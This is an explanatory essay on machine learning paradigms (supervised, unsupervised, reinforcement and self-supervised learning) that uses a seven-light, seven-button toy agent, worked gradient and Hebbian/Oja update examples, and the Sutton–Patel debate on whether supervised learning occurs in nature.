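# Supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and learning from mistakes: where an autonomous agent's training signal comes from

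## The four categories and the questions that separate them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems whose behaviour improves with data or experience. Textbooks usually sort its methods into three categories. In supervised learning, the system gets examples with the correct answers. In unsupervised learning, it gets only the examples and looks for structure in them. In reinforcement learning, it acts and then receives a number that measures how well it did. The physicist Claudius Gros, who writes about both brains and artificial systems, adds a fourth category, learning from mistakes.

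The categories classify algorithms, which is enough for many purposes. They also bear on the harder question of where the information that changes a learner comes from. The answer is easy for a program that sorts photographs, because somebody labelled the photographs. An animal, or a robot that has to keep learning without its makers present, has nobody to supply labels, and for such a learner the usual definitions begin to diverge.

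### Learners, parameters and agents

A learner is a system whose behavior depends on adjustable internal numbers, called parameters, that persist from one occasion to the next. The standard example is an artificial neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton (1989) wrote that all of a network's long-term knowledge is in its connections and their weights, and most of its short-term knowledge is in the temporary activity of its units. On this view, learning is a change in the weights or the connections.

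Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that if learning meant any use of input to improve performance, an old-fashioned chess program would be learning every time it saw its opponent's move and chose a reply. The reply depends on the move, but the program does not change, so this does not count as learning here.

The training signal is whatever information causes a learner to change its parameters. Engineers often use the phrase more narrowly. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) uses it for the "desired response" *d* that a unit receives during training. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get an output *s*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the error, *d* − *s*. The broader meaning is more useful here because many learners never receive a *d*.

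An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings, called its environment. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) gives the standard picture, in which the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward *r*, a number that may be positive or negative. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. When an agent learns, its parameters change, which changes its policy.

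### Seven lights and seven buttons

In this example, an agent faces a panel with seven lights and seven buttons. One light comes on, the agent presses one button, and then another light comes on. Each light has exactly one correct button, set independently of the other lights, so two lights may share a button. The example is based on a test in *Learning from mistakes* (Chialvo and Bak, 1997), in which a simulated network had to connect seven inputs to seven outputs in whatever arrangement the experimenters chose.

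There are 7⁷, or 823,543, possible arrangements. Finding the correct button for the first light divides that number by seven but reveals nothing about the other six lights. Kaelbling, in *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that general algorithms for learning to act by trial and error are often inefficient and do not generalize, and looks for restricted classes of policy that an agent can learn faster. No such restriction is available for the seven lights, since any of the arrangements may be the right one, so an agent has to learn the button for each light separately.

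The simplest learner for the job is a table of 49 parameters, one for each pair of light and button. When a light comes on, the agent presses the button with the highest number in that light's row, breaking ties at random. If all 49 numbers start out equal, the agent is at first right one time in seven. (A table is practical only when there are few situations; as Plaat explains, larger problems call for a neural network that approximates the table.) We can distinguish the categories of learning by asking what changes those 49 numbers.

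### How the division into three came about

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) divides learning in the usual way, by the type of feedback available. A supervised learner receives a finite collection of pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), each an input with its label. An unsupervised learner receives only the inputs *xᵢ*. A reinforcement learner interacts with an environment over time, receives no target outputs, and has to infer good behaviour from rewards that may be late and sparse.

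The first two definitions describe a data set, while the third describes the situation of a learner that has no data set until it acts. A reinforcement learner also makes its decisions in a sequence, and its feedback is less informative than a label and arrives later. The third definition therefore differs from the second in more than the type of feedback, and it is not obvious which of the differences matters.

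By 1973, learning "with a teacher" and "unsupervised" learning were familiar enough that *Punish/Reward* (Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, 1973) could define a new kind, "learning with a critic", by contrast with both. Widrow and colleagues trained an adaptive threshold element, a single unit with a two-valued output, to play blackjack. It began with no knowledge of the game or its object, and the only feedback it received was whether it had won or lost. After a win, the procedure treated each decision in the game as if it had been correct and adjusted the weights accordingly. After a loss, it treated the opposite of each decision as correct. The unit's play came close to the Thorp strategy, the optimal way to play the game. According to Widrow and Lehr, the method goes back to the mid-1960s and suits problems where uncertainty about the error makes supervised training impractical.

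The blackjack procedure can turn a verdict into an answer because a two-way choice has exactly one opposite. This doesn't work for the seven lights, where a wrong press leaves six other buttons and no single opposite. The procedure is imprecise even in blackjack, because a player can decide well throughout and still lose to the cards, and every good decision then counts as a bad one.

Hinton's survey gives the threefold division in what is probably its clearest form. Supervised procedures need a teacher to specify the desired output vector, the full list of values that the output units should take. Reinforcement procedures need only a single number that evaluates the output. Unsupervised procedures build internal models of the regularities in their input and receive no additional information. The three definitions differ in how much the learner receives beyond the input. Hinton added that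 one kind of procedure can often be converted into another. With the seven lights, a teacher who knows the correct button can easily turn supervised learning into reinforcement learning by reporting only "right" or "wrong". Going the other way takes more presses, because an agent that receives only verdicts has to find a light's button by trying them in turn, making up to six errors.

Usage of these categories is not fully consistent. Willamette University's *Reinforcement Learning*, a page of course notes, classes reinforcement learning as a kind of supervised learning because the environment gives some feedback. Gros holds that it is fundamentally unsupervised because the system itself selects what to accept as a reward. Both positions are defensible, since the first concerns whether feedback exists and the second concerns who controls it. Rothschild also blurs the distinction between instructive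 and evaluative feedback by describing supervised learning as driven by "evaluative feedback". The course notes reserve "evaluative" for the critic, which is the more useful convention. Under it, feedback is instructive if it states the correct answer regardless of what the learner did, and evaluative if it grades the chosen action without naming the best one.

### Gros's list, and learning on the job

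Gros (2008), in *Complex Adaptive Dynamical Systems, a Primer*, gives a longer list. In unsupervised learning, the system learns completely by itself. In supervised learning, an external teacher changes the connections "by hand". Reinforcement learning uses a reward signal that arrives only at the end of a series of actions, such as the result of a board game. Gros lists learning from mistakes separately, and rates it far above learning from positive feedback in normal life, because a system that picks its actions at random will usually fail. The last entry, Hebbian learning, is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb and strengthens the connection between two units when both are active.

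The four categories are defined by different criteria: the first two by who makes the changes, the third mainly by timing, and the fourth by which results the system learns from. Gros's teacher also intervenes more directly than Hinton's, which only specifies the output and leaves an algorithm to adjust the weights. "External teacher" therefore has to mean a source outside the learner that either supplies correct answers or changes the learner's parameters directly.

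Gros calls Hebbian learning a specific instance of a procedure for modifying connections. In its simplest form, the weight between units *i* and *j* grows by the product of their activities, Δ*w* = *yᵢyⱼ*. Hinton describes networks in which an outsider fixes the activity at both input and output, and there the rule stores exactly the associations the outsider chose. If the network's own activity determines the output instead, the same rule works without a teacher. Because Hebbian learning can be either supervised or unsupervised, it is not a fifth category.

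Gros holds that an autonomous cognitive system can learn only online, with no separate modes for training and performance, and this requirement matters more than the list. In his usage, a system learns online if it learns during its normal operation, and offline if it learns and performs at separate times. Much of machine learning is offline. Engineers divide their data into training and test sets, and the parameters stop changing before the system is put to use. An autonomous agent that meets Gros's requirement keeps learning while it acts, and no outsider sets its parameters directly.

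For the seven lights, an agent learning offline might study a list of the correct pairs before the panel is switched on. An online learner learns while the panel is running, so it makes its early errors in actual operation.

Gros sometimes uses a stricter definition of autonomy. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009) gives the example of a robot that plays soccer without a human controller. Gros denies that the robot is "self-active", because its program forces it to keep playing until the match ends or the battery fails, and it never considers doing anything else. The less strict definition seems sufficient for a question about training signals, since a robot with one fixed goal still has to get its corrections from somewhere.

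The ban on separate modes may also be too strict. Gros's own primer mentions a popular theory that the brain fixes the day's memories in the cortex during dreams. If that theory is right, animals do part of their learning while asleep. The weaker and more important half of the demand still holds. Nobody takes the agent out of service to correct it, and it has to live with the consequences of what it does while it is still ignorant.

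### Five questions

Since the familiar definitions vary several things at once, it helps to ask about them one at a time.

1. Who chooses the experience? Plaat observes that a supervised learner draws on an existing database, whereas a reinforcement learner generates its own examples by acting, so that what it learns now affects what it will learn from next.
2. Who supplies the signal? It could be a person, the environment, an automatic procedure or some part of the learner. Rothschild stresses that labels need not come from a human annotator. That takes some of the force out of a remark by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which Rothschild quotes: "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Squirrels have no schools, as Sutton went on to say, but they may have other sources of targets.
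3. What information does the signal carry? It may contain the correct answer, a grade for the action taken, or nothing beyond the input.
4. When does it arrive? The Willamette notes describe the extreme case, a single bit of information after a long sequence of inputs.
5. Which outcomes change the learner? The blackjack unit changed after wins and losses alike, while Chialvo and Bak's network stayed exactly as it was after a correct output.

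No category determines the answers to all five questions. Supervised learning determines the answer to the third but not the first, since a pupil who chooses which light to ask about still has a teacher. Learning from mistakes determines only the answer to the fifth, so it can overlap with either supervised or reinforcement learning.

The panel of lights can illustrate a typical case of each category. In supervised learning, an instructor decides which lights come on and names the correct button straight after each one, and the parameters move towards that button whatever the agent pressed. In reinforcement learning, the lights come on in their own order and the agent chooses which button to test. The environment immediately returns 1 for a correct press or 0 for any other, and either result may change the parameters. In learning from mistakes, the lights, the agent's choice of button and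 the immediate feedback can all be the same as in reinforcement learning, but the parameters change only after a wrong press. In unsupervised learning, the lights come on in their own order and no feedback follows a press. Every flash can change the parameters as it arrives, because the sequence of lights is itself the training signal.

That last learner may learn to predict that the fifth light follows the second. But it will keep pressing the correct button only about one time in seven, however long it watches, because the order of the lights carries no information about the buttons.

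## Supervised learning: a teacher gives the correct answer

In supervised learning, a teacher gives the learner the correct answer for each training input, and the learner adjusts its parameters to move its own output closer to that answer. An agent that only watches the lights cannot find out which buttons go with them, but a teacher who knows can tell it. Rothschild explains that the task is classification when the answers come from a fixed set, such as "cat" and "non-cat", and regression when they vary continuously, as temperatures do. The seven lights make a classification task with seven possible answers.

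Because the feedback is instructive, the agent does not have to experiment. If the third light needs button five, the instructor says "five" even if the agent has pressed nothing, so the agent could learn all seven buttons without pressing any. Barto, who developed much of reinforcement learning with Sutton, points out that a system that receives only evaluations has to try alternatives and compare the results to determine how to change.

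### What one answer changes

So far the agent has simply pressed the button with the highest score in its table. The effect of a label is easier to calculate if the scores set probabilities instead, and the usual formula for that is the softmax:

π(*b*) = exp *h*(*b*) / Σ exp *h*(*c*)

Here *h*(*b*) is the score of button *b* for the light that is on, and the sum runs over all seven buttons *c*. A higher score gives a button a higher probability, and the seven probabilities add up to 1.

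The agent also needs a measure of how wrong it is. The standard choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss, −log π(*k*), where *k* is the button that the instructor named. The loss is zero if the agent is certain of *k*, and it grows without limit as the probability of *k* approaches zero. Putting the softmax into it gives

*L* = −*h*(*k*) + log Σ exp *h*(*c*)

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, moves every score in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the slope. The first term has a slope of −1 for the score of the named button and 0 for the others. The second term has a slope of exp *h*(*b*) / Σ exp *h*(*c*) for each button *b*, which is just π(*b*) again. The update is therefore

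Δ*h*(*k*) = α(1 − π(*k*)) for the named button, and
Δ*h*(*b*) = −απ(*b*) for each of the others,

where α, the learning rate, is a positive number that sets the size of the steps.

At the start every button has a probability of 1/7. The first label raises the correct button's score by 6/7 of α and lowers each of the other six by 1/7 of α. With α = 1, this lifts the probability of a correct press from 14% to about 31%, and a second label lifts it to about 50%. The steps get smaller as the agent improves, because the correct button's score rises by α times 1 − π(*k*), the probability the agent still gives to the wrong buttons. Each label changes only the row for its own light, so the agent needs at least seven labels, one for each light, and these are enough if it always presses the highest-scoring button.

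Nothing in the update refers to the button that the agent pressed. Its current probabilities matter, since they set the size of the correction, but its actual choice drops out. Nor does a correct press stop the learning: the right button's score keeps rising for as long as the others have any probability left. (The perceptron, an early supervised unit, is different in this respect and changes only after an error.)

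### Gros's teacher works by hand

Gros, by contrast, calls learning supervised only if the external teacher changes the connections. Suppose an instructor names button five as the answer, and the agent's built-in update rule uses that answer to change its scores. This counts as supervised learning if the term is defined by input–answer pairs. Taken literally, Gros's definition excludes it, because the instructor doesn't change the scores directly.

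Conversely, an engineer who opens up the agent and types a high number into the right cell of each row has supervised it in Gros's sense without giving it a single example. Something similar could happen in practice. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton expects makers of intelligent robots to copy a robot that has already learned and let the copy carry on from there. Someone outside the new robot would then set all its parameters at once, without giving it any examples.

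A program that sorts photographs is an awkward case. Its engineers write the update rule, start it and stop it, so people outside the system make the changes, though they use software rather than making them by hand. Gros adds that supervised systems mostly have separate periods for training and performance, which seems to describe this setup, and both definitions probably cover it. The definitions clearly disagree about agents that carry their own learning rule.

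Setting a connection by hand differs from giving an answer because it bypasses the senses. A spoken answer reaches a pupil through the ears, like any other sound. Discussing whether the brain belongs to a cognitive system's environment, Gros notes that direct manipulation of the system's neurons could alter it without any sense organ registering the change, whereas changes in the rest of the environment affect it only through its senses. Gros does not allow an external teacher to make direct changes to an autonomous system, and calls such a system's learning, strictly speaking, unsupervised (though one of its modules might supervise another).

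By this standard, a child in a classroom is learning without supervision. That is reasonable if the question is who controls the child's synapses, but it doesn't help describe what information the child receives, because under it a panel with an instructor is in the same category as a panel without one. The pair definition works better for comparing training signals.

### Wrong answers, late answers and demonstrations

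One difficulty with the pair definition is that teachers make mistakes. Suppose the instructor names the right button 70% of the time and each of the six wrong ones 5% of the time. The average update to button *b*'s score is α(*q*(*b*) − π(*b*)), where *q*(*b*) is how often the instructor names *b* and π(*b*) is the agent's probability of choosing it. The average updates are all zero only when the agent's probabilities match the instructor's frequencies, so with small steps the agent settles close to 70% for the right button and 5% for each of the others. It will make mistakes as often as the instructor if it chooses buttons with those probabilities, but it will be right nearly every time if it always presses the highest-scoring button.

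Consistent errors are worse, because nothing in the labels reveals them. An instructor who always mixes up buttons three and four will produce an agent that does the same. So "the correct answer" in the definition means the answer that the teacher presents as correct. Sutton raised a related worry about language models in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that gets reward, so a learner can take advice from people and then check it. A panel that gave a reward of 1 for a correct press and 0 for any other would expose the mixed-up buttons as soon as the agent tried them, but a purely supervised agent has no such check.

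Late answers are less of a problem, because promptness matters only because it makes clear which light an answer refers to. If the instructor waits an hour and then says "third light, button five", the agent has a complete pair and can make the same kind of update. But if the instructor says only "five", the agent no longer has a pair and has to work out which light the answer was for.

Some correct answers are available only later. The label for today's weather forecast, for example, is tomorrow's weather. Rothschild notes that a chess program can similarly learn to judge positions by using the eventual result of the game as the target for its earlier judgements. This has the form of supervised learning, with a position as the input and a result as the answer. But unlike the weather, which a forecaster can't affect, the result of the game depends partly on how the program went on to play.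 The result is also a label for how good the position was, so the program still has no teacher to give it the correct move.

Demonstrations are the hardest case. Suppose a robot watches through a camera as a person waits for the third light and then presses button five. If the robot's possible actions are simply "press one" to "press seven", and it can recognise which button the person pressed, the demonstration works as a label. But a real robot acts by sending commands to its motors, and the video shows what the robot should achieve without showing which commands would achieve it.

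A learner sees a demonstration as images but acts through motor commands, and its body differs from the demonstrator's. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, call this the retargeting problem and describe two ways of dealing with it. In goal imitation, the learner tries to bring about the same change in the world, here a pressed button, by whatever movement works. In action imitation, it learns which of its own movements correspond to the movements it sees others make. Either way, it needs experience of its own body as well as of other people's.

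Engineers often get round the problem by teleoperation, in which a person directly supplies the robot's motor actions. The recording then consists of camera images paired with commands in the robot's own terms, and ordinary supervised learning can begin. According to Dupoux and colleagues, this limits how many new skills robots can acquire, and how fast and agile those skills are. Some recent systems train first on videos of people and infer "latent actions", hidden variables that stand in for the missing commands. They need less teleoperation, but they still need some. (Perfect pairs would not remove every difficulty, since one small error can take a robot into situations that the demonstrator never met.)

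A demonstration can therefore show a learner which button to press but give no information about which motor command to use. Whether it counts as supervision depends on what we take the learner's output to be.

### Does supervised learning occur in nature?

The same ambiguity runs through the dispute over Sutton's claim that supervised learning does not happen in nature. Sutton made the argument to Patel in 2025 and again on the Sequoia podcast in 2026. Put together, the two versions come to this:

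1. Supervised learning requires targets for the learner's outputs, that is, examples of the behaviour it ought to produce.
2. An animal's outputs are the movements of its muscles.
3. Nobody gives an animal examples of the right muscle movements. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes around with no targets for those actions. They experience one event following another, and the consequences of what they do.
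4. Teaching does not change this. A teacher can say that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil has to find the muscle movements that produce the word.
5. School is in any case a recent and peculiarly human arrangement, and squirrels learn about the world without it.

Sutton concludes that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that supervised learning plays no part.

Khurram Javed, the former student, adds an argument to the third and fourth steps, based on the retargeting problem. If Javed moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a very different sound would come out. Other people could not supply the right muscle movements even if they wanted to, because they do not know them.

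Some of the evidence on infants supports Sutton. Dupoux and colleagues cite research that children do not begin walking by imitating other people, and that they roll and crawl first. Infants' early sounds do not resemble the speech around them, and children with hearing loss make such sounds too. But the same paper also cites evidence of imitation in several species and in human children, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement to Patel that there is no basic animal learning process called imitation.

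The second step is the weak one. When Patel objected that children try to make the sounds their mothers make, Sutton granted that they may want to produce the same sounds and denied only that they have targets for the actions. But a child who says "wawa" and hears "water" can notice how the two differ, which is more than learning that the attempt failed. If babbling has already taught the child how mouth movements change the sound, the child can work out a correction. Sutton is right that no one supplied the movements, but the child is still learning from a correct answer that an adult supplied as a sound.

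Learning that Paris is the capital of France works in much the same way for a pupil who can already pronounce the word. The lesson changes which word the pupil gives in reply to the question, and the teacher supplies that word regardless of what the pupil guessed. The agent at the panel also had a teacher, even though the instructor did not explain how to bend a finger.

Some of school fits the pair definition of supervised learning well, but Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, went too far when she told Sutton that all of school is supervised learning. Pupils also practise and get marks, and as Rothschild observes, people do not master mathematics just by generalising from large sets of questions and answers, because teachers also explain rules. Sutton replied that even the Paris case is "not literally supervised learning", which is true in one sense. A photograph classifier gets its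 label in the same format as its output, so a program can compare the two directly, whereas a pupil hears a sound that the brain has to turn into a target.

The fifth step concerns how much imitation matters. Patel raised the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture evolves. As Patel describes Henrich's view, nobody living in the Arctic could reason out how to hunt a seal, because there are too many steps, from making the bait and finding the animal to preparing the meat so that it does not poison anyone. Each generation has to start by imitating its elders, perhaps with small changes, and knowledge accumulates that way. Sutton agreed, but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". The two disagree far more about what needs explaining than about how the hunter learns. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the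 way to understanding human intelligence, while Patel wants to know why humans can build semiconductors and squirrels can't.

The seal hunt shows what a demonstration can supply. An apprentice who can already walk, cut and tie knots has solved most of the retargeting problem, and can treat the elders' choices of bait, place and meat preparation as answers. Trial and error would be a dangerous way to find out which preparation is poisonous.

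Patel (2025) conceded in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that human cultural learning is not the supervised learning that language models do in pre-training, their first phase of training on text. People are not literally predicting the next token, the word or fragment of a word that comes next. Patel also argued that imitation is only reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses one token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted. This confuses how soon the feedback comes with what it contains. In pre-training, the model receives the actual next token regardless of its guess. If it received only a grade for its guess, it would still have to search for the right token.

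Squirrels may also be a convenient choice of animal, because some other species do teach. In *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (2006), Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe found that older meerkats bring young pups dead or disabled scorpions and switch to live ones as the pups grow. The adults respond to the pups' begging calls, which change with age. When the researchers played recordings of older pups' calls to groups with young pups, the adults brought more live prey. Pups given extra practice on live scorpions without stings also became better at handling them than pups given dead ones.

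This meets the definition of teaching that Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed in 1992. A teacher changes its behaviour in the presence of a naive observer, at some disadvantage to itself or at least without immediate benefit, and the observer learns sooner as a result. But the definition does not require the teacher to provide an answer, and the meerkats do not seem to provide one. The adults make the pup's mistakes less dangerous, but the pup still has to find out for itself how to seize a scorpion. The equivalent at the panel would be an instructor who chose an easy order for the lights but never named a button. Meerkats show that an animal can be taught without supervised learning, so they are weaker evidence against Sutton than they first appear.

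Human instruction is a better counterexample, although even there the learner partly decides what counts as an answer. Dupoux and colleagues cite findings that children prioritize demonstrations marked as teaching and consider how reliable and trustworthy the person seems. The cross-entropy update, by contrast, treats every label as equally reliable.

Sutton's own account of animal learning also includes correct answers of another sort, because he counts prediction among the basic processes. He described it to Patel as predicting what will happen and then seeing what happens. The outcome is the correct answer, whatever the animal predicted. Rothschild therefore suggests that, although nature gives animals no ready-made labels, brains may construct, without a teacher, supervised problems out of ordinary experience, with each moment supplying the label for the prediction made just before it.

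## Unsupervised and self-supervised learning: the data supply the signal

An unsupervised learner receives no correct answers or rewards, so its training signal must come from the inputs. Ghahramani (2004), in *Unsupervised Learning*, describes the goal as building a model of the inputs that is useful for reasoning, making decisions, predicting and communicating. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, lists narrower goals, such as grouping similar inputs, compressing inputs, or estimating how probable they are.

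Infants seem to learn this way before they can do much else. Dupoux and colleagues cite findings that babies can distinguish individual faces of both humans and monkeys at six months, but have specialised in human faces by nine months. Between six and twelve months, they also get better at hearing the contrasts of their native language and worse at hearing foreign ones. Nobody corrects babies when they confuse two monkey faces, so the most likely explanation is that their perception adapts to what they see and hear most often.

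### What the lights can teach

In *Unsupervised Learning* (1989), Barlow argued that sensory information that arrives without reward or punishment is useful to a brain because it is redundant, meaning that some of the input is predictable from the rest. If seven lights came on equally often and in random order, an observer would have almost nothing to learn. But if the fifth light followed the second 80% of the time, an agent could learn the pattern by counting how often each light follows each of the seven. This takes 49 counters, and after a few hundred flashes the agent could predict the sequence about as well as anyone could.

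It still has no information about the buttons. After a million flashes, each of the 823,543 arrangements is exactly as likely as it was before the first flash, and a better algorithm would not change that.

Watching can still reduce how much teaching the agent needs later. Suppose the agent sees the panel through a camera, and no two images of the same light are quite alike. If it first sorts the images into seven clusters, an instructor has to name only one button per cluster. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, argue more generally that images, video and text are rich in structure while labels and rewards are sparse, so most of what an algorithm learns must be about the data themselves.

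### Hebbian learning and runaway growth

The classic unsupervised rule is Hebbian learning, in which a weight grows by the product of the activities at its two ends. Take a unit with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and an output *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. After each input, each weight changes by

Δ*wᵢ* = α*xᵢy*

where α is again the learning rate. Suppose that both weights start at 0.5, that α is 0.5, and that the same input, (0.8, 0.6), arrives over and over. The first output is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The first weight therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the second by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The same input now produces an output of 1.05, which makes the next change larger, and so on. In this example the output grows by half each time.

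| Inputs so far | Hebb: weights | Hebb: output | Oja: weights | Oja: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.78, 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.66, 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.20, 1.03 | 1.58 | 0.76, 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.83, 1.50 | 2.36 | 0.78, 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1,862, 1,397 | 2,328 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.00 |

The growth does not depend on this choice of numbers. Course slides from MIT include a proof that if the weights change continuously, their squared length (the sum of their squares) rises at a rate of 2α*y*², which is never negative. An input can therefore change the direction of the weights but cannot shorten them.

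Gros calls this runaway learning. It is a particular danger for an agent that never stops learning, whereas an engineer who trains a network offline can stop before the weights get too large. Giving each weight a maximum would limit the growth, but Gros points out that learning may then push the weights to their limits and leave them there, where they store information poorly. Gros prefers a rule that steers the sum of the active incoming weights towards a set value, so that some connections weaken as others strengthen.

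Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, worked out a rule of this sort. It starts from the assumption that the unit rescales its weights after every Hebbian step so that their squares add up to 1. A biological reason for this could be that the synapses of one neuron compete for a limited supply of receptor molecules, membrane or energy. If the weights have length 1 before a small step, the step stretches them to a length of about 1 + α*y*². Dividing by that length is nearly the same as subtracting α*y*²*w*, which gives

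Δ*wᵢ* = α*y*(*xᵢ* − *ywᵢ*)

The subtracted part grows with the square of the output, so it becomes strong when the Hebbian part would otherwise make the weights grow without limit. In the example, the first output is again 0.7, but the first weight now rises by only 0.5 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.16. The weights settle at 0.8 and 0.6, where the output is 1 and the term in brackets is zero. The unit doesn't have to measure the total length of the weights, because each weight's change depends only on its own input, its current value and the shared output.

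The rule is more interesting when the inputs vary than when one input repeats. Suppose two noisy sensors point at the same lamp, and the unit receives each reading as a deviation from that sensor's average. Both readings have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they mostly rise and fall together. On average, plain Hebbian learning multiplies the part of the weights that treats the sensors alike by 1 + 1.8α at each step, and the part that contrasts them by only 1 + 0.2α. With α = 0.1, twenty steps multiply the first part by about 27 and the second by about 1.5. The product rule thus finds the right direction by itself, and Oja's extra term is needed only to fix the length. The weights end up equal, at about 0.71 each (or −0.71 each, depending on where they started). The unit therefore learns to average the two sensors, which cancels much of their separate noise, without any label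 indicating that both measure the same lamp.

Statisticians call this direction of greatest variance the first principal component. Oja proved that the averaged version of the rule converges to it if one direction has strictly the largest variance and the starting weights are not exactly at right angles to it. But this component may not be the one that matters. If a flickering ceiling light affected both sensors more than the lamp did, the unit would learn the flicker. The rule is also hard to scale up. Tyulmankov notes that several such units would all learn the same component unless something, such as inhibition between them, made them learn different ones. *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025) describes Oja's rule as difficult to apply directly to networks with many layers.

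Dresp-Langley (2022), in *From Biological Synapses to “Intelligent” Robots*, explains that Hebbian learning counts as unsupervised because it has no explicit goals or correction functions. That fits the plain Hebbian rule better than it fits Oja's, in which the term *ywᵢ* can be read as the unit's reconstruction of its input from its output. On that reading, the unit's target is its own input, and *xᵢ* − *ywᵢ* is the reconstruction error. Tyulmankov describes Oja's rule as a reversed version of the perceptron's rule.

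### Turning data into questions and answers

Self-supervised learning makes this trick explicit. Dupoux and colleagues describe it with a task generator, *G*, a procedure that takes a raw sample *x* and turns it into an input and a target:

(*x*_in, *x*_tar) = *G*(*x*)

A network *f* with parameters θ then produces an output from *x*_in, and a loss *L* measures how far the output is from *x*_tar. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the data as small as possible:

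θ* = arg min E[*L*(*f*_θ(*x*_in), *x*_tar)]

From here on, the procedure is the same as in supervised learning, but *G* obtained the target by splitting up the sample, so nobody had to add it. For the lights, *G* might turn the recorded sequence "two, five, one" into two pairs: two with target five, and five with target one.

Language models learn from text in the same way. From the five words of "The lion chases the zebra", *G* can make four pairs. The last pair has the input "The lion chases the" and the target "zebra". (Real models use tokens rather than words, with vocabularies of many thousands.) Suppose only four continuations are possible, and the model gives "antelope" a probability of 50%, "zebra" 20%, "mouse" 20% and "piano" 10%. The cross-entropy loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. If the four scores were separate parameters, as in the table for the buttons, one step with α = 1 would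 raise the score for "zebra" by 0.8 and lower the others by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of "zebra" would rise to about 44%, and the loss would fall to about 0.81. In a real network the scores depend on shared weights, so one correction also affects predictions in many other contexts.

"Antelope" loses the most, although it would have been a good way to finish the sentence. The target is only the word this writer happened to choose. Over many similar sentences, the corrections balance out when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, just as an agent with an unreliable instructor learns to match how often the instructor names each button. The model learns what people tend to write next, which may or may not be true.

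### How to classify language-model pre-training

All the usual labels have been tried on this procedure, and each has something to be said for it.

Language models can be called unsupervised because nobody labelled the text they learn from. Graves and Clancy accordingly present them as a leading example of unsupervised learning. The term also fits Ghahramani's definition naturally, since the model receives only the text. The lack of labels matters in practice because a company can collect far more text than it could pay people to label.

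The case for calling self-supervised learning "supervised" is that the model makes a prediction and the loss compares it with a given answer. In *The illusion of unsupervised learning* (2020), Negrinho asks why it should matter that nobody produced the answers for the purpose of training a model. For example, a description of a photograph is a label if a company hires somebody to write it, but the same words are part of the data if the company finds them under the photograph on a website. The training algorithm could be identical in both cases, so the distinction concerns where the words came from and not what the learner does with them.

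The term "imitation" emphasizes that people wrote the targets. Suppose a log records each light at the panel, followed by the button a skilled operator pressed: "light three, button five, light one, button two". A model that learns to predict the next entry will learn all seven correct buttons without a label or a reward, although it could never have learned them from the lights alone. The algorithm is the same as before, but the log contains the actions of somebody who already knew the answers, as does a great deal of text. A language model also avoids the retargeting problem found in robotics, because it produces words, just as the writers did.

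But imitation describes where the data came from, and not all of the data came from people. Some text consists of temperature records or the output of other programs, and a model that predicts the next temperature isn't imitating anyone. Even when people wrote the text, the model doesn't copy any particular person. It has to predict the writing of experts and cranks alike, and if careless operators had written half the log, it would learn their errors in proportion.

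Yann LeCun, who did much to popularise the term "self-supervised", once preferred "unsupervised". In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Synced (2019) reported that he had since replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" in the comparison. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and Ishan Misra called "unsupervised" an "ill-defined and misleading term" because it suggests learning with no supervision at all, whereas these systems get far more feedback than ordinary supervised or reinforcement learners do. Counting the training signals supports their point. A five-word sentence provides four targets for next-word prediction, while a photograph in a classification task provides one label and a game of blackjack provides one result.

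The term "self-supervised" is also flawed, because a language model does not supervise itself; its targets come from the text. But it is still the best of the four terms, because it implies both that there are targets and that nobody added them. IBM's *What is self-supervised learning?* similarly classes the method as technically a subset of unsupervised learning, but one that optimises against a ground truth. In terms of the five questions, the pre-training signal contains the same kind of information as a supervised one, and the people who supply it do not mean to teach.

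### The designer's part

Unsupervised learning, often described as learning without a teacher, still requires someone to choose the data, the task and the loss. These choices can matter as much as labels would. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that the data and the task generator typically require considerable human expertise.

Even the choice of measurement units can determine what a system learns. Suppose an engineer switches the second lamp sensor to a unit ten times smaller, so that its readings are ten times larger. Its variance is now 100 and the covariance is 8. Oja's rule will settle on weights of about 0.08 for the first sensor and 1.00 for the second. The system's output used to average two equally good sensors, but now depends almost entirely on the second.

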